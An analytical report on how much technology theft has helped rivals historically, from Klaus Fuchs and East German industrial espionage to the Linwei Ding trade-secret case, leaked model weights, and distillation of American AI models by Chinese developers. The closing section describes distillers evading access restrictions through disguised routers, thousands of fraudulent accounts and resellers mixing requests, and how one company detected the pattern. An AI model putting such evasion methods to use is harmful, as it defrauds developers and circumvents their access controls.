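Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the British atomic bomb project and then the American one. He confessed in January 1950 that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. The Nuclear Museum says he passed on secrets of the American project and detailed information about the hydrogen bomb. Others at the Los Alamos laboratory, including the physicist Theodore Hall, also gave the Soviets information. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

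Three estimates put the time saved by the spying at two years or less. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work by one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, told an interviewer quoted in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) that spies had saved one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years.

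In 1946, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, which provides a rough check on how much time Fuchs saved. If he saved six months to two years, the test would otherwise have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951, which fits the forecast.

Some of the people making these claims wanted credit for the bomb. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers credited the success to their information. The scientists were incensed and published the secret record to show what they had achieved themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, but said they still had many questions to answer. Frank Close, who wrote a book about Fuchs, gives the spying more weight. The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon* reports that he judged Fuchs's information to be the basis of the Soviet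 project.

Close and Flerov could both be right, because the Soviet Union needed much more than a design. Flerov said that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designing a bomb takes five years, building the plutonium industry takes four, and a country does both at once. It will have a bomb after five years, or after four if it steals the complete design on the first day. The theft replaces five years of design work but saves only one year, because the plutonium industry still takes four years to build. Stolen data could also contain errors or deliberate falsehoods, so Soviet scientists had good reason to check it before they relied on it.

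### East Germany's industrial spies

East Germany's foreign intelligence service stole technology from many industries for decades, so its records are better evidence than a single bomb project of how much theft usually helps. The main database of what its informants sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses it to measure the economic returns from the theft.

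The database contains 189,725 reports from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. The busiest informant, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344 of them, while the median informant sent four. Staff of the Stasi, the ministry for state security, tagged each report with keywords such as "Microcomputer" or "Metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson used the most common keywords to match reports to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the matched reports concerned computers and electronics.

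They then looked at total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For each industry, they counted the reports that arrived over three years for every million euros of output. They compared this with the change in the gap between West and East German productivity over the next three years. In simplified form, they estimated that

change in gap = −0.049 × reports per million euros of output + other influences.

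The gap is measured in logarithms, so one more report per million euros reduced the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 5%. An increase of 1.4 reports per million euros (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. An industry that had been three times as productive in West Germany as in East Germany would then be about 2.8 times as productive. The other influences include patent applications, the initial size of the gap, and anything specific to an industry or a year.

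The Stasi didn't choose its targets at random, which could distort the result. For example, it may have spied hardest in industries it expected to fall behind, or in ones that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only variation in spying that the Stasi's later plans were unlikely to have caused. One version relied on informants already in place in 1970. Another used cases where productive informants suddenly stopped reporting, often after retiring or losing their jobs. Both gave larger effects (−0.066 and −0.121), but neither was statistically significantly different from the main estimate.

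They also checked whether East German spying seemed to help 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany. They found no such pattern, as expected, since East Germany didn't share what it stole with those countries. The result for East Germany is therefore unlikely to be a statistical accident.

The total benefit was modest. On the 2017 figures, East Germany was about 35% as productive as West Germany in 1989, and would have been about 33% as productive without the spying. The published article, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimates a larger effect, with the ratio 13.3% lower without the spying, at about 30%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the method of calculation, but East Germany remained far behind in both estimates.

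### Who benefits most from stolen knowledge

Spying helped most where East Germany was already close to West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into quarters by the size of the starting gap. In the quarter where East Germany was closest, a report had about six times the effect it had in the third. In the quarter where East Germany was furthest behind, they couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

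Their explanation is absorptive capacity. Engineers who already understand most of a technology can use the missing piece, but others may not be able to. Another, simpler reason could be that the electronics industry was far behind and received most of the reports, so many of the reports may have repeated what East Germany already knew.

A few reports produced most of the benefit. From 1980, the Stasi graded the reports it received, and it gave only 2.8% of them the top grade, "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson estimate that one of these reports had more than 70 times the effect of an average one. But the grades were imperfect, since reports graded low-value also seemed to help, while "valuable" ones had no clear effect.

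East Germany's electronics industry shows that theft can help without closing a gap. East Germany stole more in electronics than in any other field, but it fell further behind West Germany while doing so. In 1989, West Germany's electronics industry was about 5.2 times as productive as East Germany's. According to the 2017 simulation, it would have been about 6.6 times as productive without the spying.

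East Germany's one-megabit memory chip was an especially expensive disappointment. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of such a chip. In 1988 informants supplied the technology, information on manufacturing and a sample. East German engineers had copied the IBM 360 computer years earlier, but according to OODA Loop, the historian Kristie Macrakis thinks spying stopped yielding progress when the country turned to advanced chips. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says technology stolen by the Soviet Union also often led to technical dead ends.

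### Whether theft replaces research

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson's estimate implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of reports lowered patent applications by about 0.16 per million euros of output, or roughly half the average. Managers may have seen little point in inventing what the Stasi could get for them. Meyersson calls industrial espionage "a way to keep up" and says it is not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

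However, patents are a poor measure of research in a planned economy. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2024) explains that most East German patents let any state-owned organisation use an invention freely, and that the inventor got a single payment of up to two months' salary. Glitz and Meyersson themselves found no clear link between East German patents and later productivity growth. The loss of patents may therefore have done the economy little harm.

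Hünermund and Hipp also found a lasting benefit, which counts against the view that theft only makes engineers lazy. They followed 25,218 East German inventors into reunified Germany, where most had to find a new employer because their old one had closed or changed completely. Inventors in fields where spies had provided more Western knowledge were more likely to keep patenting, apparently because they had learned something from the stolen material that they could use elsewhere.

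The spying itself was cheap. The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that its yearly operations cost about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Mark in the late 1980s. Glitz and Meyersson estimate the benefit at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark in 1988. They advise caution about these figures, and the budget comes from an official with a reputation to protect. The comparison also leaves out what factories spent trying to turn the reports into products, which was a great deal for advanced chips.

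East Germany's economy differed from today's in ways that could change the results. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* mentions central planning, the Western trade embargo and older methods of spying. But the embargo also makes the case more relevant to AI, because export controls can make theft more attractive even while they make stolen technology harder to use. Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and East Germany relied increasingly on spying as those governments tightened the rules.

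### Why some weapons are harder to copy

Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a country that is behind has an advantage, because it can copy what the leader paid to develop. Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues that this has become much less true of advanced weapons.

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with an unusually large number of big guns, in 1906, and Imperial Germany soon built comparable ships. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though it had far better communications than Germany had and could use cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli, who compare the two rivalries, attribute the difference to the increased complexity of weapons, which has changed how countries produce them and made the best ones harder to imitate.

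A simplified calculation shows why complexity matters so much. If a machine has 100 essential parts and each works 99.9% of the time, all of them work together about 90% of the time. With 10,000 such parts, they almost never all work. To get back to 90%, each part has to work 99.999% of the time. A machine with 100 times as many parts therefore needs parts that fail only a hundredth as often. (Real aircraft have backups for many parts, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

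In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli similarly argue that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. They add that China was behind in jet engines and aerospace software as well as stealth, and that its older J-15 fighter had also suffered from such problems.

Blueprints don't contain everything engineers need to solve these problems. Engineers learn much of it through practice and never write it down. Economists call this tacit knowledge. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A spy who copies the drawings of an engine still lacks what its engineers learned over years of finding out why earlier versions failed.

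Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, accepts much of this argument for the most advanced weapons. But in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he objects that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. This seriously limits the argument, because a country doesn't have to match its rival's best fighter if it can destroy the airfield with missiles. The two cases also differ in more than complexity, since Imperial Germany was an industrial leader when it copied the Dreadnought and may have had more absorptive capacity relative to Britain than China had relative to the United States. The argument explains well why a stolen design can be of little use, but there is less evidence that copying has declined in general.

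### When democracies steal

Industrial espionage isn't peculiar to dictatorships. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, the United States had an elected government by the standards of the time, although most adults couldn't vote. American spies in that period searched Britain for new machines and for skilled workers to run them, according to a history by Doron Ben-Atar that Glitz and Meyersson quote. Ben-Atar thinks the United States became the world's industrial leader by illicitly taking inventions from Europe.

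Like East Germany, the young United States was behind, and the leader was trying to keep its technology at home. Britain restricted both the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. West Germany, by contrast, spied on political and military targets, but Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence that it conducted industrial espionage on any meaningful scale. They point out that it faced no embargo and so had less to gain. East German industry also had little worth stealing.

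This makes it hard to blame theft on authoritarian government alone. The leading AI developer today is a democracy and its main challenger is not, so we can't tell from the present alone whether China's form of government or its position behind the leader does more to encourage theft. The American case suggests that position matters a lot. Authoritarian rule could still make theft easier to organise and hide, and the Stasi had a branch office inside Carl Zeiss Jena.

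### Military threats and schools

In 1870, Prussia defeated France at Sedan and France became a republic. France then expanded primary schooling in the 1880s. The expansion could have been a response to the defeat or a result of democracy, and we can't tell which from France alone.

*Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) used data on Europe over the last 150 years and on a larger set of countries since the Second World War. IDP, a Brazilian institute, puts the sample at 3,140 observations in its summary, *What is the relationship between education and military power*. The study found that countries facing military threats invested more in education. Democracies invested less than other countries, all else equal, but increased their investment more in response to threats.

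A government might also provoke its neighbours and build schools as part of the same nationalist programme. To address this, the 2014 draft of the study by Aghion and colleagues also used rivalries in a country's immediate neighbourhood, which the country's own school policy is less likely to have caused, and the result held. The draft said that education investments "increase in response to" threats, while the published article says only that the two are associated.

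The finding supports the idea that a threatened ruler needs capable people. It fits less well with the theory that rulers who depend on more supporters provide more public goods, because democracies should then spend more on schools even in peacetime. Schooling is also an ambiguous kind of welfare. IDP mentions that mass education could unify regions where people spoke many dialects, which is useful for an army. A child who learns to read benefits whatever the government's reason for building the school, but the same school can teach obedience and hatred of neighbouring countries.

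### The Cold War and the welfare state

During the Cold War, communist governments promised jobs and security, and Western governments had to show that workers could also be secure under capitalism. The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that fear of communism led Western Europe to build its welfare state. Public social spending in 18 rich countries rose from 10.6% of GDP in 1960 to 21.5% in 1990, but ageing populations and growing wealth could explain much of the increase.

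Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter*, tested the idea on 16 Western European countries and five communist ones (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union) between 1961 and 1989. They measured how much each country's social spending changed every year as a share of its economy, and asked whether it followed the average change in the opposing bloc. Their model is

ΔY = ρWy + Xβ + ε,

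where ΔY is the change in a country's social spending, Wy is the average change in the rival bloc, X stands for other causes such as economic growth and the number of old people, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The number of interest is ρ. If ρ is 0.28, a rise of one percentage point in the rival bloc goes with a rise of 0.28 points at home.

The table gives Obinger and Schmitt's estimates of ρ when countries respond to what the rival bloc spent the year before. They couldn't distinguish the starred figures from zero.

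| Period | All 21 countries | Western countries only |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1989 | 0.28 | 0.06* |
| 1960s | −0.15* | −0.31* |
| 1970s | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 1980s | 0.22* | 0.10* |

The effect is clear only in the 1970s. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that the rivalry was mostly military in the 1960s and shifted to living standards when relations between the blocs improved. If they are right, the kind of rivalry matters more than its intensity, and welfare gains most when governments compete for approval and are less worried about an attack.

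Communist governments tried to win support through social policy. After months of unrest in Poland in 1971, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev urged Polish leaders to win support by modernising their social policies. East Germany's new leadership promoted consumption and social benefits under the slogan "unity of social and economic policy". About 3.6 million people had left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up, so its rulers knew that citizens compared the two systems. *The Cold War and the Welfare State in Western Europe* (Petersen, Mioni and Obinger, 2022) argues that Western European governments also used social policy to secure mass loyalty.

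The statistical evidence is weaker than the sample of 588 observations suggests, because in this version of the model every country in a bloc faces the same rival average in a given year. That leaves fewer than 30 separate years to compare, and the effect depends on ten of them. The 1970s also brought oil crises and unemployment, which pushed up social spending everywhere. Obinger and Schmitt say the result holds when they allow for the oil crises and for common trends. However, they didn't find the stronger effect they had expected in countries close to the other bloc, where people could watch its television. Western countries with strong communist parties didn't respond more either. Rivalry probably contributed to the welfare state, but the study doesn't show that it was one of the main causes in the West.

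Higher spending helped some groups more than others. Communist governments gave soldiers, police and party officials better pensions and other privileges, much as one would expect of rulers who depend on a small group of supporters. Local officials could also use benefits to control the people who received them.

### What weapons took away

Rivalry could still reduce welfare overall by diverting money from hospitals to tanks. A co-editor of the book *Warfare and Welfare* writes in ScienceNordic that funds do tend to flow to the military just before and during a war. In the long run, though, higher defence spending doesn't generally reduce spending on pensions, unemployment benefits or health care. Public spending rose so much in the mid-twentieth century that governments often had room for both.

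That may hold more for rich countries than for poor ones. Western Europe had fast-growing economies and American protection. Obinger and Schmitt call the communist welfare states premature because they had grown too large for their economies to support. They also report that many historians think military and social competition together helped bring down the communist governments. A weaker rival may therefore raise welfare spending for a while and then fail to sustain it. Spending figures also can't show how much better off people would have been if their governments had never needed the weapons.

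### How far these cases apply to AI

A thief who copies a model's weights gets exactly the same model as its owner, with nothing to rebuild and no parts that might fit badly. Soviet scientists with Fuchs's notes still needed plutonium, and someone who steals a drawing of a jet engine still has to build the engine. In this respect, theft should be more useful in AI than it was in any of these cases. The Stasi's experience also suggests this, because most of the benefit came from a few excellent items.

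But the thief still needs chips to run the model, just as a country with a stolen bomb design still needs a plutonium industry. Chips are the kind of physical product that East Germany struggled to make even when it had a sample to copy. A small team of hackers could run the model on a few chips, but a country that wants millions of people to use it may need more chips than it can buy or make.

Algorithmic secrets are closer to what Fuchs supplied, because they can keep researchers from wasting months on ideas that don't work. The East German results suggest that this kind of theft helps a laboratory just behind the frontier much more than a beginner, so China's best laboratories could benefit more than most governments. Six months made little difference to a nuclear standoff that lasted decades, but it is about as long as the measured gap between the best closed and open-weight models.

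The thief also has to improve the model or keep stealing. East Germany mostly kept stealing, and its electronics industry fell behind anyway. A Chinese company is less likely to give up its own research, because it has customers and competitors that an East German state enterprise didn't have. Military users also face the problem that Gilli and Gilli describe. A stolen model has to work reliably with the sensors, software and people around it, and the thief's aircraft would differ from the original owner's even though the weights would be identical.

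Earlier rivalries are less reliable evidence about welfare than about theft. Governments built schools and paid pensions when they needed soldiers, workers and loyal citizens. Rivalry could encourage them to offer medical or educational AI for the same reasons, particularly if people in other countries are comparing the results. But if AI made soldiers and workers much less necessary, the Cold War would be a poor guide to what governments would do for them.

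## Court cases and disclosed thefts of AI technology

Researchers can measure what East Germany stole because its files survived its collapse. They have no comparable files on AI theft, so the public record consists of what prosecutors, companies and journalists have disclosed. A conviction is the strongest evidence, because a jury has heard both sides and must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal charges and civil complaints give only the accuser's side. Companies know a lot about their own break-ins but have reasons to play them down. Outsiders can rarely check what anonymous sources tell a newspaper.

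In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Less than seven months later, the judge threw out the economic espionage part of the verdict.

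### What Ding took from Google

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics chips run AI efficiently in Google's data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges he copied confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023.

The jury found that the former Google engineer took trade secrets about the hardware and software for training and running large models. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built around graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI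 secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Ding's files were closer to algorithmic secrets than to model weights, which were not among the seven categories of secrets in the case. A company would still have needed thousands of chips to use the files.

Reports of the amount vary. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000, and at trial presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages. The number of files or pages is a poor measure of their value. The Stasi, for example, had thousands of reports that were nearly useless.

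### Two ventures in China

In June 2022, less than a month after the copying began, Ding received emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company working on software to speed up AI training. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. He spent that winter in China and joined meetings to raise money for the company.

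By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it while still working for Google. Zhisuan proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains new companies. The indictment says that in November he agreed to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

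A few days later, he pitched the company to investors at the programme's demo day in Beijing. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) calls the pitch the most important presentation of his life. A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group that month mentioned experience with Google's platform of 10,000 chips and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Ding also sought support from the Chinese state. A presentation for potential investors cited a 2017 government plan for AI and quoted rules that encourage domestic chips and algorithms. In December 2023 he prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, saying that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. According to an internal memo from the same month, Zhisuan intended to sell to customers including government agencies and universities.

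Google noticed new uploads that December. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He had already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing when he resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned about the Beijing pitch, searched his network history and found the uploads that had begun 19 months earlier.

### The verdict and the partial acquittal

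After an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets and that prosecutors hadn't shown he intended to use them for his company or for China.

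The two offences differ in who is supposed to benefit. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge couldn't apply because no government had sponsored him. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

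Prosecutors therefore didn't have to prove that Ding worked for Beijing, only that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August 2026, Chhabria ruled that there was too little evidence of such knowledge or intent between May 2022 and April 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government". Chhabria let the theft convictions stand.

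The dates probably explain much of the judge's decision. The presentation about national policy, the talent application and the memo about government customers all come from November and December 2023, more than six months after the period the judge considered. They show that Ding wanted state support once he had a company to promote, but they are much weaker evidence of what he wanted when he copied the files. The Justice Department had also claimed that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips, but the judge evidently found the evidence insufficient.

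### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria gave Ding one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was.

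In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). At the sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though Ding could have been persistent in taking files and hopeless at turning them into anything for a government.

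Ding also has to pay about $189,000 in restitution, slightly more than a year of the salary Rongshu had offered him. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was also fined $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Either way, the financial penalty looks small compared with what a successful AI company could have earned him.

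Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked entities, under a law from early 2023 against the theft of American trade secrets. It said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said China's AI progress came from its own research and investment. MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The denial contradicts the State Department's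 claim that MiraclePlus provided seed capital, but not necessarily the indictment, because Ding could have signed the agreement without ever receiving the money.

MiraclePlus grew out of the Chinese branch of the Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator and has backed some of China's most promising start-ups. Its founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive. On the public evidence, it looks more like an ordinary venture investor than a front for an intelligence service, although the government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury.

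### Charges over chips and lawsuits between companies

Some other recent criminal cases concern hardware and allege evasion of export controls rather than theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China.

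Companies also accuse each other of theft when no foreign government is involved. In August 2025 Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but let xAI file a new version. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal or had used what they took.

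The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sued a former senior vice president in November 2025 after he joined Intel. TSMC said he would very likely pass its secrets to Intel, and Intel said it had no reason to think the claim had merit. The suit concerned manufacturing know-how, which a rival chipmaker has the equipment and engineers to use.

In the xAI and Ding cases, the accuser had much more evidence about the employee than about the organisation that was supposed to benefit. An employee leaves traces on the old employer's network, but it is much harder to see what happens at the new employer or in a foreign ministry. A company can also sue partly to slow a competitor down or to discourage its own staff from leaving, so a complaint is better evidence that the company wants to protect its market position than that its rival stole anything.

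### Leaked weights and stolen weights

The best-known leaks of important models' weights began with someone who already had access to them. In February 2023, Meta started giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, a trusted recipient apparently broke the terms of access, and nobody had to breach a laboratory's security.

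A public leak can help a hostile state as much as a theft, because the state can download the model too. But a public leak doesn't give one country an advantage over others, and it is poor evidence that any government was willing to steal.

The *New York Times* reported in 2024, citing two unnamed people, that an outside hacker had broken into OpenAI in early 2023 and read an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. According to the report, the hacker didn't reach the systems that held the models, and executives believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told its staff about the break-in but not the public.

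No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights in any of these cases, which is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### What the thieves appear to have wanted

Ding's conduct fits commercial goals best. He had a well-paid job offer, and later his own company and investors to impress. He started copying before the Rongshu emails cited in the indictment, so the offer may not have been his original reason, though Reuters reports that Rongshu was trying to recruit him when the thefts began.

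His patriotic statements are harder to interpret, because an applicant to a state talent programme has an incentive to say that his work will help the country, whether or not he cares. The Justice Department describes such programmes as offering salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring foreign knowledge to China. If that description is right, a government can make theft more attractive without ordering it, by rewarding people for what they know and not asking where they learned it. Such a programme would also attract many honest scientists, so joining one is weak evidence of theft.

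### Who gets caught

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology he had allegedly stolen. The marketing helped expose him, because Google discovered the earlier uploads only after it learned about his pitch. A thief who quietly gave the same files to an intelligence service might never have appeared in court.

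Known cases could overstate the share of thefts committed by insiders looking for money if thefts by intelligence services become public less often. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose these insiders commit 60 thefts and intelligence services commit 40. If 30% of the insider thefts and 5% of the intelligence thefts become public, insiders will account for 18 of the 20 known cases, or 90%, but only 60% of all thefts. The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights by a state is therefore only weak evidence that no state has stolen any.

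Companies and prosecutors further narrow which cases become public. A company may keep a theft private, as OpenAI did with its break-in, because publicity could worry customers and investors. Prosecutors choose cases that they can win and that match the government's priorities. American prosecutors have made China a priority for years, so the number of Chinese defendants doesn't measure how much more China steals than other countries do.

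### Researchers wrongly accused

Under the first Trump administration's "China Initiative", a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, the Justice Department prosecuted American academics of Chinese origin. Most of the prosecutions failed, and rights groups criticised the campaign.

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to go on trial. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over his work in China, and the jury couldn't agree on a verdict. The judge acquitted him in September 2021, concluding that Hu had been caught in confusing rules and had made no definitive attempt to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). His case is therefore not evidence of Chinese technology theft.

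The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The Wire China describes Ding's case as exactly the kind the Justice Department then wanted to focus on, a brazen theft of critical technology from a critical company. Defenders of enforcement can also point out that judges acquitted Hu completely and Ding in part, so the courts check prosecutors who claim too much.

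That reply works well for Ding's theft convictions, which rest on documents he demonstrably copied, but less well for the espionage charges, where prosecutors again said more about China than they could prove to the judge's satisfaction. *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Chhabria rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. An acquittal also comes late for someone who has spent years under suspicion. If Chinese-born engineers expect such treatment and leave the United States, the country will lose a great deal of knowledge without any theft.

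## Copying American models through distillation, and the effect of countermeasures

A company can distil a rival's model by asking it questions, as any customer does, and training its own model on the answers. It doesn't need an insider like Linwei Ding, who could copy Google's files because he worked there. Since February 2026, American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of asking American models many millions of questions for this purpose, often through accounts opened under false pretences.

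### Why a developer would buy answers

Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous dataset. In post-training, the developer refines how it handles particular tasks, such as writing software. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways a stronger model can help train a weaker one. The stronger model can write problems and good solutions for the weaker model to imitate. It can write out its reasoning step by step, known as a chain of thought, so that the weaker model learns a method as well as an answer. It can also clean up training data and grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading can require a strong model, because a weak one can check a sum but can't tell whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language.

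In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI's computers had already done the hard reasoning. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the results of one expensive query, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

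Buying a model's answers also costs far less than building a closed frontier model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, a top Anthropic model released later that year. At that price, the tokens would cost $7.5 million to $20 million. The real bill was probably lower, because some of the tokens were in questions, which cost less, and unofficial resellers charge a fraction of the normal price.

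Stealing weights usually means breaking into a network or recruiting an insider, and both are crimes. The law on distillation is much less clear. OpenAI restricts customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. But breaking a company's terms isn't automatically a crime. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) cites a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance who said that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* treats it as an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Charges of unauthorised computer access might fit better if the distiller used false credentials, but American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment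 against someone in China.

A distiller therefore has a high chance of success, low costs and a small expected penalty, all of which make theft more worthwhile. But a distiller gains less than a thief who takes the weights, because distillation transfers only selected skills.

### From suspicion to formal accusation

Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

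In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, and had used disguised third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The company said most of the hostile activity it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted help with coding, using software tools, and reasoning through long tasks.

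Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, so the distillers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning might look innocent. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from coordinated accounts.

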